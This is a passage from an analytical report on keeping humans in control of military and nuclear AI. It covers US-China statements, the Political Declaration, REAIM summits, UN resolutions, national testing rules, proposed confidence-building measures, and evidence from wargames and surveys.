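The US-China texts of 2026 are much broader. In May the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). China's account of the September summit, which Lonergan quotes, includes the sentence "AI must be kept under human control". But Xinhua's list of eight agreed outcomes, published the same week, has no such sentence. Its only items on AI are the dialogue and the channel for AI incidents.

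When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi said the two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The article attributes this statement only to Xi and doesn't mention military or nuclear decisions. Xi may have had other dangers in mind. Lonergan notes that Beijing also sees AI as a possible threat to the Communist Party's rule.

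Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a more specific agreement on American television the next day. According to AsiaOne, he put it in three ways: humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and neither side should launch a "major military operation" without human involvement. No written statement released after the talks contains this agreement, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither government has explained how it will work.

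Bessent's three versions would have very different effects. For decades, navies have used ship-defence guns that, once a sailor switches them to automatic, fire at incoming missiles without further human approval. The first version would seem to forbid this, unless switching the gun on counts as involvement, and might also forbid A's patrol vessel from steering itself. The other two would allow both, because neither is a major operation, and would probably require no change in what either military does now. They would also not cover the frigate incident, which could start a war without anyone having launched a major operation.

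### Russia and the other nuclear-armed states

Russia has not joined any of these declarations. Su and colleagues report that it was reluctant when Washington sought a shared commitment from the five nuclear powers that the NPT recognises (China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States). Their source is an American statement from July 2024, so this account of Russia's position comes from a rival government.

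India, Israel and North Korea did not endorse the Seoul text either. Along with Pakistan, they are outside the NPT and its meetings. Su and colleagues think this also limits what the five will accept at those meetings. The five may not want to accept limits that don't bind the other four. North Korea has gone furthest in the opposite direction, with a 2022 law on nuclear forces that provides for a strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers its command system. The law could mean that officers, not a machine, would carry out a prepared plan, but it shows how fear of losing the leadership can produce something like a dead hand.

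Horowitz offers an explanation for this pattern in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. The more confident a state is that it could retaliate after a first strike, the less reason it has to take risks with AI in its nuclear forces. If so, states that doubt they could retaliate are the least likely to promise human control, even though their promises would matter most.

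In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Nearly 120 states voted for it, fewer than ten voted against and more than 40 abstained. The United States and Russia voted against it, although the United States had promised human control three years earlier. But nuclear-armed states often oppose General Assembly resolutions about how they manage their arsenals, so the vote is weak evidence that either government wants machines to make nuclear decisions.

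### From warning to order

Suppose B's early-warning satellites detect what looks like a missile launch from A. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and one from a nearby submarine may take half that or less. In that time, B must detect the launch, decide whether it is an attack, work out possible responses and, if its leader chooses one, send the order.

Software already separates the heat of a missile launch from fires and reflected sunlight in satellite data, and AI might do this faster or recognise fainter signals. But there have been no large nuclear attacks to learn from, as Horowitz points out, so engineers would have to train the program on simulations.

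A warning system trained on simulations can report misleadingly high confidence that an attack is real. Suppose it raises one false alarm every ten years and real attacks come once in a thousand years. Then only about 1% of its alarms are real. But if half of the simulations were attacks, the system may greatly overestimate how often attacks happen, and its screen could show a 99% chance that an alarm is real.

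Officers assess a satellite warning of a missile attack by comparing it with radar and other information they have. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov distrusted the Soviet warning partly because it showed only a handful of missiles, when he expected a real American attack to involve hundreds. An AI system could combine satellite data, radar tracks, intelligence reports and troop movements into one estimate, which might catch an error that a tired officer would miss. However, an officer who sees only the final estimate has fewer oddities to notice, and a state that trusts the system may assign fewer officers to look for them.

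**Options.** Staff then present the leader with possible responses, perhaps with estimates of casualties and of how many of B's missiles would survive if B waited. AI could prepare these in seconds, leaving the leader more time to think. But it could also determine the outcome by omitting an option. If the program lists three kinds of strike but leaves out waiting for the radar to confirm the attack, a leader with six minutes may never consider waiting.

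Someone has to confirm that a launch order is genuine and send it to the crews. Parts of this step have long been automated. Horowitz describes the American system for sending launch orders, which passed an order on automatically once a human had activated it. By most accounts, the Soviet Perimeter system would have transferred launch authority to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and got no answer from the General Staff.

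In this example, a human gives the order, even if AI has supplied the warning, the estimate and the list of choices. The 2022 and 2024 promises differ in how they treat these stages.

| Stage | What AI might do | Does the 2022 wording require human involvement? | Does the 2024 wording require human control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Pick out a launch from other sources of heat | Yes, if the report is critical to the decision | No |
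| Assessment | Estimate whether an attack is under way | Yes | No |
| Options | Write and rank the responses | Yes | Doubtful |
| Decision | Choose whether to launch | Yes | Yes |
| Sending the order | Confirm the order and pass it to crews | Yes | Doubtful |

Neither promise keeps AI out of nuclear decisions. The 2022 wording would allow a program to assess the warning as long as a person took some part. Horowitz describes the two statements as promises not to integrate AI into key nuclear decisions, but neither text says that.

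The phrase "the decision to use nuclear weapons" doesn't specify which human decides, so a system like Perimeter might satisfy it if local commanders still had to turn the keys. Su and colleagues add that nuclear-armed states differ in how they authorise launches and how much they reveal about the process. The phrase also sets no minimum time for the decision, and control could mean either giving the order or failing to cancel one. A machine could also put bombers on alert or move missile launchers out of their bases without breaking the promise, because neither is "use", but either could frighten a rival into acting first.

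#### How much a human in the loop helps

Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, propose mapping such a sequence as an event tree, a method engineers use to analyse accidents in nuclear power stations. The analyst starts with a first error, such as an AI system detecting missiles that are not there, and estimates how often each safeguard would fail to stop it.

With invented numbers, suppose B's system reports a false attack twice a year. Other sensors fail to correct one false report in 1,000, officers fail to catch one in 100 of those, and the leader orders a strike in one of every 50 cases that remain. The chance of an accidental launch is then

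2 × 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0000004 a year,

or one in 2.5 million. If the system performs well for several years, officers may stop checking it so carefully and miss one false report in ten instead of one in 100. The risk rises to one in 250,000, although the same people occupy the same posts and the leader still gives the order. It could rise further if engineers trained the backup on the same simulations, because both programs might then make the same mistake.

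Officers may also trust a machine too little. If the AI correctly identifies a false alarm and they ignore it, keeping them in the process has made things worse. Horowitz expects people to overestimate a technology and trust it too much while it is new, then trust it too little once it has improved beyond its reputation. More human involvement may therefore not always mean more safety, but this is not a reason to remove people from a decision that nobody could reverse.

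### What states are known to be doing

Most of the public evidence consists of governments' stated policies and what outsiders infer from those governments' forces and fears. There is much less evidence about what governments have bought or tested.

American policy is the clearest. In the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to the president's decisions on nuclear use. In December 2024 Congress added a statement of policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out such decisions. At about the same time, General Anthony Cotton, then head of U.S. Strategic Command, said AI could help by automating data collection, speeding up processing and sharing data with allies faster, according to Saltini and Pan. He also called for research into how errors in AI models might cascade and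 how AI might enter nuclear decisions indirectly.

In the best-known American test of a related system, in 2021, the command responsible for warning of attacks on North America used AI to search data from many sensors for early signs of military activity, hoping to gain days of notice. The results could plausibly affect how officers interpreted a missile attack, although the system was not meant to confirm one. The United States is also replacing much of its ageing NC3 equipment, which gives it many opportunities to add AI. None of this establishes that an AI model now assesses missile warnings.

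China has stated its policy in the Lima sentence and in general calls for human control. The Pentagon reports that China is building early-warning satellites and radars that would let it launch its missiles before an incoming attack lands. A state that adopts this posture has only minutes to judge a warning, so it has a stronger reason to automate the judgment. But this is an inference about motive, and the satellites would be useful even without AI. The evidence of AI in Chinese intelligence work is more direct. Su and colleagues cite a tool for military analysis and decision support that the Chinese military adapted in 2024 from a public language model by the American company Meta. They do not connect the tool with nuclear weapons.

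Russia has the longest known history of nuclear automation. Horowitz notes disagreement about how the Soviet Perimeter system worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. Perimeter did not use machine learning. Russia has also developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can carry a nuclear warhead, and Vladimir Putin announced a successful test in October 2025. A human would presumably decide to launch Poseidon, but it might then travel for days without a crew. This is strong evidence that Russia accepts more autonomy in nuclear delivery than the United States does, but only weak evidence about who or what would assess an attack warning in Moscow.

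Conventional weapons could matter as much as nuclear systems. Su and colleagues warn that AI might help conventional forces track mobile missile launchers and strike them accurately. If state A acquires this ability, state B might fear losing its launchers early in a war and decide to fire sooner, even if A has truthfully promised that only humans will decide on nuclear use.

### The argument over their value

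The best argument for these statements is that they set a limit all rivals can accept. Horowitz sees the Lima agreement as a sign that the United States and China share an interest in avoiding an inadvertent war. Su and colleagues observe that the principle doesn't require states to change their arsenals or strategies, and they expect that any wider agreement in the near future will also have to avoid requiring such changes.

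A promise can also help officials at home who want to keep humans in control. Suppose a contractor offers the American government a program that would assess an attack and raise the forces' alert level without waiting for an officer. An official who opposes the idea can cite the 2022 commitment, the posture review and the view of Congress. A promise may have less effect in China, though still some. Outsiders know little about how a summit statement there reaches the officers who write specifications.

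Supporters also see the statements as a start. Before Lima, a Chinese diplomat could decline to discuss human control of nuclear weapons because Beijing and Washington had no agreed position on it. Now the two sides can at least ask each other what the Lima wording means. Progress since then has been disappointing. The two governments have produced a broader sentence about AI and an unwritten agreement about military operations, but they have not publicly explained the narrower Lima sentence on nuclear weapons.

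Critics reply that governments give up nothing by making this promise, so it is not a credible signal of their intentions. No leader is known to have wanted a computer to decide whether to start a nuclear war, so a government would make the promise whether or not it planned to rely heavily on AI elsewhere in the process. Saltini and Pan go further and argue that such commitments create "a false sense of security". In their view, governments may come to believe that they have reduced the danger when they have only ruled out its least likely form.

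The critics are right that a rival should learn little from such a promise. Refusing to make such an easy promise could in principle reveal more, but Russia may have refused because the United States proposed it, or because Russia was at war with Ukraine, which the United States was arming.

The promise may become harder to keep, however. If submarines off the coast cut B's warning time to eight minutes, or an AI system outperforms B's officers in every exercise, some of B's generals will want to let AI decide more. A rule that B adopted when it was easy to follow could then restrain them, if officials had built it into procedures, training and equipment. That would be a benefit, though A could not see whether it had happened.

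### More precise promises

Su and colleagues suggest working in two steps. All nine nuclear-armed states would first accept the general principle. They would then identify the nuclear systems in which AI worries them most and agree on technical red lines for those. Drawing the lines around functions would help to avoid the endless argument about what counts as AI. A short list might forbid any automated system to

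- start or approve a launch, including because a human has failed to respond in time;
- raise the alert level of nuclear forces;
- serve as the only basis for judging that an attack is under way;
- remove the choice of waiting from the options given to a leader.

Su and colleagues don't propose these items, and governments would object to some of them. A state that wants a dead hand would reject the first, and the third might slow a state that has only one kind of warning sensor. But an official could tell whether a planned system broke any of the four, which is hard to judge for a promise of "human control". Horowitz's suggestion of an agreement on human involvement in early warning would overlap with these items, and it fits the historical record better than a rule about launch, because the dangerous error in 1983 was in the warning.

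In Brookings' paired American and Chinese proposals, Tianjiao Jiang asks for a shared definition. It would help most if it included numbers. For example, both governments could promise that at least two officers will examine the original sensor data before anyone briefs the leader, and each could write that requirement into its orders.

Saltini and Pan want the United States and China to agree that AI must not increase the risk of nuclear war, then set a maximum for the chance of an accidental launch, such as one in ten million a year. They would rather regulate the result than the method, so each state could choose how to meet the limit. They take the idea from American regulators, who in 1986 set a goal of less than one large radioactive release per million years of a reactor's operation.

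The risk of an accidental launch is harder to estimate than the risk of a reactor failure, because engineers can test pumps and valves thousands of times, but nobody can observe how a president reacts to thousands of real warnings. Experience could not confirm the figure either, since it would take about 30 million years without an accidental launch to be reasonably sure that the rate was below one in ten million a year. Each state's estimate would therefore depend on the assumptions in its model. Saltini and Pan accept that states may be unable to quantify the risk with confidence, but think that trying would still show how little a promise of human control guarantees. A rival would find a promised rate of one in ten million no easier to check than a promise of human control, so the method seems most useful within one government, to compare two designs or to find the safeguard that matters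 most.

#### Which breaches could come to light

Su and colleagues think it is practically impossible to get the access needed to verify promises of human control, even between states that cooperate. Outsiders would also struggle to tell how much an AI program had influenced a decision. Still, a few breaches could become public.

A rival would be most likely to detect a breach that involves hardware. It can watch tests of an uncrewed nuclear torpedo or bomber, so a ban on such weapons would be easier to police than a rule about who assesses a warning of attack. A state might also announce a breach itself. A "dead hand", a system meant to retaliate even if the country's leaders are killed, deters an attacker only if the attacker knows about it, so its owner has a reason to disclose it. But the Soviet Union kept its version, Perimeter, secret, and Western researchers learned about it largely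 from former Soviet officials around the end of the Cold War.

Contracts, budget hearings and leaks might reveal a program that ranks strike options or raises alert levels. The United States publishes far more about its military purchases than China or Russia does, so an American breach is more likely to become known. American officials may therefore be more willing to sign a precise rule if it covers things that satellites can see in all three countries.

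Gradual reliance on a machine would be the hardest breach to discover. B's regulations may require an officer to examine each warning, and an officer may sign every form, even though nobody has disagreed with the program for years. A defector could hand over the regulations and the forms without exposing the problem. B's own commanders might find out only by feeding false warnings into exercises and counting how many the officers reject, and they would have strong reasons to keep the result secret.

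## Official texts: testing norms and responsible military use

Governments have written several pages on military AI in general, covering how they should test systems, train the people who use them and check that new weapons are lawful, whereas their nuclear promises usually take up a single sentence. Testing matters in the frigate example because A sent its vessel to sea before finishing its tests.

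### The Political Declaration

The United States presented the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in February 2023 and formally launched it that November. Its ten measures are not legally binding. States that endorse it agree that military AI should undergo "appropriate and rigorous testing and assurance" for each defined use and throughout its life. If a system keeps learning after deployment, the state should monitor it to check that its safety features still work. People who use a system or approve its use should have enough training to understand its limits and avoid trusting it too readily. States should also take steps such as legal reviews to keep its use lawful, and should be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

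The measures don't specify how much testing is enough. If A puts its patrol vessel through 30 simulated encounters and it never makes a dangerous turn, the true rate of dangerous turns could still be as high as about 10%. After 3,000 encounters without one, the upper limit would be about 0.1%. A could call either programme appropriate and rigorous.

The promise to share information is even weaker. Endorsing states will "release appropriate information" about how they carry out the measures, but each state decides what is appropriate. Developers should use methods and data that the state's own defence staff can audit. An audit might help A's admirals find a fault in the vessel, but B would not see the results.

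Vergun (2023), in *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*, reported that 47 states had endorsed the US declaration as of November 2023. By March 2024 there were 54, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024), which also reported that they met for two days and planned three working groups. China and Russia did not join. DailyAI's *31 Countries endorse US guardrails for military use of AI* suggested that they may have objected more to who wrote the declaration than to what it said. China's behaviour fits this explanation, because it endorsed a separate text on responsible military AI from a summit in The Hague in the same month that Washington presented its declaration there.

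The declaration also depended heavily on American leadership. Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* reports that the process stopped after the change of administration in 2025.

### The REAIM summits

The Netherlands and South Korea lead a series of summits on responsible AI in the military domain (REAIM), which companies and academics also attend. The Call to Action from the first summit, in The Hague, warned that militaries could cause unintended harm by adopting AI without enough research, testing and assurance, but could also fall behind by adopting it too slowly. States saw a need to share more lessons about reducing risk, but they did not agree on a testing procedure or regular reports. More than 50 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the text, according to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026),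 a commentary from a school of international studies in Singapore. Russia did not take part.

In Seoul in September 2024, REAIM (2024) produced a Blueprint for Action that mentions testing protocols, formal accreditation and training programmes, but states committed only to further discussion about developing such measures. They also encouraged legal reviews, confidence-building measures and the exchange of good practices. More than 60 countries endorsed the Blueprint, including the United States but not China or Russia. Just Security attributes China's refusal to endorse it mainly to the clause on human involvement in nuclear decisions.

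The third document, *Pathways to Action*, which REAIM published in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, is much more practical. It advises governments to write testing requirements into their doctrine and purchasing rules, and to link each system to the specific uses they have tested it for. It also recommends that operators receive structured training before using a system on operations, and that militaries keep audit trails and have a way to report incidents.

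If A had followed this advice, its navy would have had to decide whether it had tested the vessel for patrolling without a radio link near foreign warships, and someone might have noticed that it hadn't.

The A Coruña document also contains the most detailed passage on CBMs in any of these texts. Under it, states should share their policies, oversight arrangements and methods of legal review and risk assessment. They should also hold table-top exercises, consider arrangements for communicating in a crisis and explore visits to facilities or centres of excellence. The visits come closest to inspection, but the host would choose what visitors saw. States need to share information or arrange visits only where they themselves judge this consistent with their national security.

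There is also no regular meeting, like the one under the Vienna Document, at which one state could question another about its answers. RSIS reports that an independent commission set up by the first summit recommended a permanent dialogue, but the A Coruña text does not include one.

#### Why support fell

Only 35 of the 85 countries attending the summit signed the declaration there, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. RSIS counted 40 signatories about three weeks later, and the list in *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has 45, including Britain, Pakistan, Türkiye and Ukraine but not the United States, China or Russia. Because such lists keep growing, comparing the first day's total with Seoul's exaggerates the decline in signatories. But this was the first REAIM document that neither the United States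 nor China endorsed.

The more practical advice may have deterred some states, though the text is voluntary and full of exceptions. China's earlier objection doesn't explain its refusal this time, since the A Coruña text omits the nuclear clause. CFR's *Military AI adoption is outpacing global cooperation* suggests that countries unsure of their future relations with Washington found it hard to sign a statement that the great powers might oppose. RSIS adds that the summit took place months late, after governments had lost some momentum.

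### The UN resolutions

The UN General Assembly includes nearly every government, but its resolutions on military AI are less demanding than the summit texts. The Assembly adopted the first, 79/239, in December 2024. States affirmed in it that international law applies at every stage of a military AI system's life and encouraged one another to address the opportunities and risks, according to UNODA's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*. They set no standard for testing or training. The resolution passed by 159 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions. The United States and China voted for it, with only Russia and North Korea opposed.

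The resolution also asked the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, to collect governments' views. Only 31 states responded, compared with 73 in a similar exercise on autonomous weapons the year before. Bruun and colleagues take this as a sign that states' positions are less developed on military AI in general than on autonomous weapons. In the resulting report, Guterres encouraged states to consider regional CBMs and to set up a process covering all of military AI. UNIDIR's contribution, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain and Its Implications* by Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues, proposed using the UN to develop practical CBMs, with repeated legal reviews and rigorous training at national level.

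The second resolution, 80/58 of December 2025, provided for three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026. It passed by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi voted against. According to a United Nations transcript, the Dutch delegate who introduced the text said that some states were ready to move quickly while others were still developing national approaches. This probably explains why the sponsors asked only for talks.

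Klare (2025) notes in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the United States had supported a similar resolution a year earlier. In its *Explanation of vote*, the United States said it would reject any UN effort to control AI but would welcome discussion of military AI outside the UN. Three months later it declined to endorse the A Coruña text, which came from outside the UN, so the choice of forum can't be its only objection.

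| Text | Support | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | 54 states by March 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| Call to Action, The Hague, 2023 | More than 50 states | Endorsed | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| Blueprint for Action, Seoul, 2024 | More than 60 states | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| Pathways to Action, A Coruña, 2026 | 45 states | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
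| UN resolution 79/239, 2024 | 159 votes | For | For | Against |
| UN resolution 80/58, 2025 | 167 votes | Against | Neither opposed nor abstained | Against |

The American entries changed because the administration changed. A signature shows what a government was willing to say when it signed, but it is poor evidence of how that government's navy tests a patrol boat.

### What militaries publish about testing

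Published procedures are better evidence, because officials are supposed to follow them and auditors or legislators can ask whether they did.

#### The United States

The most detailed public American rule is Pentagon Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons. The January 2023 version requires developers to verify the software, test each weapon in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who tries to defeat it, and retest the software after changes. Senior officials review most new autonomous weapons before development begins and again before forces receive them, and lawyers review them too. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review for an urgent military need. The directive covers only weapons, so it would not apply to an unarmed patrol vessel with faulty navigation software.

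Since then the Pentagon has weakened its supervision of testing. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office that oversees operational tests from 94 staff to 46. That office publishes an unusually open yearly report on how individual weapons performed, although much of the detail remains secret. In January 2026 a new Pentagon AI strategy listed test and evaluation among the areas where officials should remove obstacles to rapid adoption. Just Security notes that the strategy mentions responsible AI only in a subtitle and sets no limit on how the military uses AI beyond "any lawful use".

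Both changes make it easier to field a system that testers have doubts about, though neither repealed the directive. The armed services carry out most tests themselves, so a smaller oversight office may not make the tests worse.

#### China and Britain

China publishes much less. Its Central Military Commission issued new regulations on testing military equipment in 2022, but outsiders have seen mainly summaries in state media. These describe performance tests, trials in combat-like conditions and checks on equipment already in service. In a 2021 position paper, China said that weapons using AI should stay under human control and that people should be able to suspend them at any time. Chinese diplomats have also spoken in favour of national legal reviews, but China has not published how it conducts its own. So little text is public that outsiders can't say whether China loosened or tightened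 its rules in 2025 and 2026.

Britain tightened its published rules shortly before that period. JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence directive of November 2024, covers all military AI, not only weapons. Each defence organisation must appoint a senior officer responsible for its use of AI, and project teams must assess ethical risks and plan how to test the system. In 2016 the ministry published an account of how its lawyers review new weapons, but it keeps the reviews secret. The government's defence review of June 2025 called for much greater use of AI and autonomy, so British testers may now face the same pressure as American ones.

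#### What a rival could learn

A rival reading these documents would learn more about the United States than about any other country, including that it had halved its testing office. That could reasonably make the rival more worried about American accidents, while a similar cut in China might go unnoticed.

Even from complete rules, B could not learn how A had tested a particular vessel. The rules might require trials in fog, but B would not know how long A's engineers spent on them, how often the vessel failed, or whether a later software update brought back an old fault. A also has a reason to withhold these details, since they could help B improve its own weapons.

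### The argument over voluntary measures

Governments also disagree about what such texts are for. Russia and Türkiye have treated CBMs as useful in themselves, while Britain holds that a treaty could not achieve what CBMs can. Pakistan and the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries, insist that CBMs cannot replace binding rules.

One argument for the Russian and Turkish view is that states can start using confidence-building measures at once, without first agreeing on what counts as an autonomous weapon. Another is that if both sides are going to keep their drones anyway, they need some way to explain accidents.

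Russia's support is less convincing because it voted against both UN resolutions on military AI and opposed a discussion of responsible military technology at the OSCE. Türkiye endorsed the A Coruña text but abstained in December 2025 when the General Assembly urged states to finish the elements of an instrument on autonomous weapons, with a view to negotiations. As a leading exporter of armed drones, Türkiye could lose much more from a strict treaty than from a data exchange. The argument may still be right even if these interests explain the two governments' positions.

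Britain's best reason is that banning a weapon does not explain an incident. A treaty might forbid A to field weapons that nobody can control, but B's captain would still need to know why this vessel turned. The treaty talks also concern weapons that select and attack targets, but militaries use AI for many other purposes.

However, states can put a confidence-building measure into a binding agreement, as Washington and Moscow did with missile launch notices in 1988. A treaty on autonomous weapons could similarly require states to report accidents. Britain is right that a ban alone would not require such reports, but a treaty could include both.

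The events of 2025 support the position of Pakistan and the Non-Aligned Movement. When the new American administration let the Political Declaration's meetings lapse, other states had no legal grounds to complain. Countries with weaker armed forces also have more reason to want limits, because they are more likely to have these weapons used against them than to deploy them, and advance notice that armed drones will patrol a border does little to protect the people living there.

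States can also break binding rules, as the Soviet Union did with its biological weapons programme, or withdraw from them. In 2025 Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they would leave the convention banning anti-personnel mines. The convention required them to explain their reasons and wait six months, so other governments had warning, whereas a state can abandon a voluntary pledge without telling anyone.

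Pakistan has been able to support both approaches. It endorsed the Seoul and A Coruña texts and, according to Bruun and colleagues, was one of 42 states that declared themselves ready in September 2025 to move towards negotiations on autonomous weapons. CBMs and binding rules mainly compete for diplomats' time and political support. A government that dislikes a treaty can point to its voluntary pledges as a reason not to negotiate one, and this is probably what Pakistan and its allies fear most.

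### The November 2026 decision on autonomous weapons

On 21 November 2026, governments agreed in Geneva to start developing international rules on lethal autonomous weapons. They met as parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which bans or restricts arms such as blinding lasers. According to The New Indian Express's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), the 128 parties agreed to "launch the elaboration of an international instrument" and to work on it over the next two years. Some parties had objected to "negotiate", and the conference decides by consensus, so every party had to accept the text.

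Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* records that in October a large majority of the General Assembly backed further work on the subject. During the Geneva conference, the campaign's *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted more than half the world's governments in favour of a treaty. But the United States and Russia, which have the technology, were reluctant to accept binding limits, and Washington had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement. Stop Killer Robots called the outcome "watered-down". Either government could have blocked a stronger text, so one would probably have failed.

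The decision leaves open whether the rules will be legally binding. It also does not settle which weapons states will ban and which they will only regulate. The conference's president, Julien Thoni, described this as the main task ahead.

Earlier disagreements will make that task harder. Bruun and colleagues report that in the 2025 talks, China, Israel, Russia and the United States wanted to keep the word "lethal" in the description of the weapons. Most other states wanted to remove it, because a state might otherwise claim that the rules did not cover a weapon that only injured people or damaged ships. Most governments accepted the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment" but disagreed about its legal force. Austria and Pakistan argued that existing humanitarian law already requires such control, while the United States argued that it does not.

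The working draft from those talks has a section on further measures to help states comply with humanitarian law. Duties to test weapons, train operators and carry out legal reviews would fit there. If the final text were binding, these duties would turn parts of the Political Declaration into law. B would still not see A's test results. The rules might not even cover the frigate incident, because A's vessel turned towards the frigate without selecting a target or firing.

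## Surveys, wargames and simulations: how people respond to these measures

Signatures show what governments will say in public. To find out what they would accept, UNIDIR held a closed workshop in late May 2024 with delegates from every UN regional group and presented its ten ideas for CBMs. The delegates scored 16 versions of those ideas from 1 (none) to 4 (high), once for acceptability (political feasibility) and once for impact (how much good they expected the measure to do). UNIDIR's *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* gives the averages, half of which appear here.

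| Measure | Acceptability | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Public commitment to write a national AI strategy | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Voluntary publication of best practices in testing | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Military talks on scenarios that could escalate | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Agreed principles for the riskiest uses of AI | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Publishing the steps of a legal review | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Code of conduct for autonomous weapons | 3.0 | 3.2 |
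| New international mechanism on AI safety | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| UN expert group on CBMs for AI | 2.5 | 2.7 |

### What the delegates would accept

Measures with higher impact scores did not tend to be less acceptable. Across all 16 versions, impact and acceptability have a correlation of about 0.5. Without the UN expert group, which came last on both, the correlation drops to about 0.1. Military talks did well on both, although Puscas slightly overstates their position by ranking them among the most acceptable measures, since five other versions scored higher on acceptability.

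The main exception is the measure with the highest impact score. States would identify the most dangerous uses of AI and agree on principles for them, perhaps in a joint declaration that ruled some uses out. Delegates scored its acceptability 0.4 below its impact, the widest gap of this kind in the survey. Puscas suggests that the commitment discouraged some delegates. National strategies scored higher for acceptability than for impact, probably because a government can write one without promising its rivals anything.

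Delegates seemed to like the idea of exchanging testing practices, but the version they scored was very mild, with each state publishing whatever lessons it chose. They were less keen on describing their own procedures. Publishing the steps of a legal review scored 3.0 for acceptability, compared with 3.3 for paying to train reviewers.

A low score may also have little to do with a measure's merits. Puscas points out that some states want a treaty on autonomous weapons and may see a code of conduct as undermining that position. Small delegations may have marked down the expert group because they already struggle to cover existing meetings.

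Most of these differences are too small to support strong conclusions, and Puscas presents the scores only as an illustration of what the participants thought. If 20 delegates voted, one delegate changing a 2 to a 4 would move the average by 0.1. UNIDIR also chose whom to invite, and a government that sends someone to a workshop on CBMs presumably has some interest in them.

The averages also count every delegate equally, so military talks could score 3.4 even if one delegate in 20 rejected them outright. That rejection would matter a great deal if the delegate represented China or the United States. The impact scores are diplomats' guesses about what would reassure a naval officer.

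### Losing a machine and losing a crew

Wargames come closer than surveys to showing how officers would respond. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams and gave each team 30 minutes to plan a response to an incident. In the scenario, the fictional country Katunia had shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over a neighbouring US ally. Four teams read that the aircraft was an unarmed drone, while the other three read that it was a crewed plane and that all four people on board had died. The rest of the scenario was identical.

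All three teams that lost a crew proposed military strikes on Katunia, and none of the teams that lost a drone did. If the type of aircraft made no difference, a split this clean would happen by chance only once in 35 times. The drone teams preferred diplomatic protests, fighter escorts for later flights or a show of force, and some players joked about the loss. They still worried that ignoring it would invite more attacks.

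Because the crew died, these games can't separate the effect of having people on board from the effect of losing them. Lin-Greenberg addressed this in a survey experiment with 158 American officers, some of whom read that the pilot had been rescued or captured. Those officers still chose a stronger response, on average, than officers who read about a drone.

This evidence makes it easier to believe a promise by A not to respond if B disables A's patrol vessel. American officers seem willing to tolerate the loss of a machine, so A could probably keep that promise.

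The games are much less informative about how B would react if the vessel rammed the frigate and killed sailors. Lin-Greenberg studied the side that lost the machine, but B would be in the position of the teams that lost a crew. The drone was also remotely piloted and had done nothing wrong, so nobody had to decide whether it had malfunctioned.

Restraint could also encourage attacks. In another wargame, Lin-Greenberg found that leaders may be more willing to shoot down a rival's drones if they expect little retaliation.

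In *Algorithms and Influence*, Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg (2022) used survey experiments with American national security practitioners to test whether AI changes decisions in a crisis. According to a Cato Institute summary, AI use by either friendly or rival forces had a significant effect on what the practitioners decided. If so, a state that tells its rival that software made a decision could change the rival's response, even if the damage is the same.

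#### Autonomy as a signal

In the wargame behind RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), players commanded forces that included autonomous systems, and the speed of those systems led to unintended escalation. This was one exploratory game without a comparison group, so it shows that such escalation is plausible but not how common it would be.

The players also changed how much their systems could do without human approval in order to signal resolve, which complicates some of the proposed CBMs. A captain who hears that a nearby fleet has switched to automatic fire might take this as a helpful warning, but it could equally be a threat, since nobody in that fleet can now hold the guns back. A rule requiring states to announce such changes would give them an official channel for making that threat, but also for announcing a return to human control, which might help to end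 a crisis.

Similarly, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that automation may make nuclear threats more credible because it reduces human control. If that is right, a government that promises human control gives up a small bargaining advantage, so the promise involves slightly more sacrifice than its critics assume.

### Knowing what a rival has

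The closest thing to a test of partial transparency is a pair of tabletop exercises run in early 2023 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes how 29 players, all with at least ten years of national security experience, advised a fictional state in a crisis with a nuclear-armed rival. The organisers randomly assigned them to two groups. One group received an intelligence estimate of the rival's AI capabilities, while the other learned only that the rival had some. The rival followed a script and became more violent in each of three rounds, whatever the players did.

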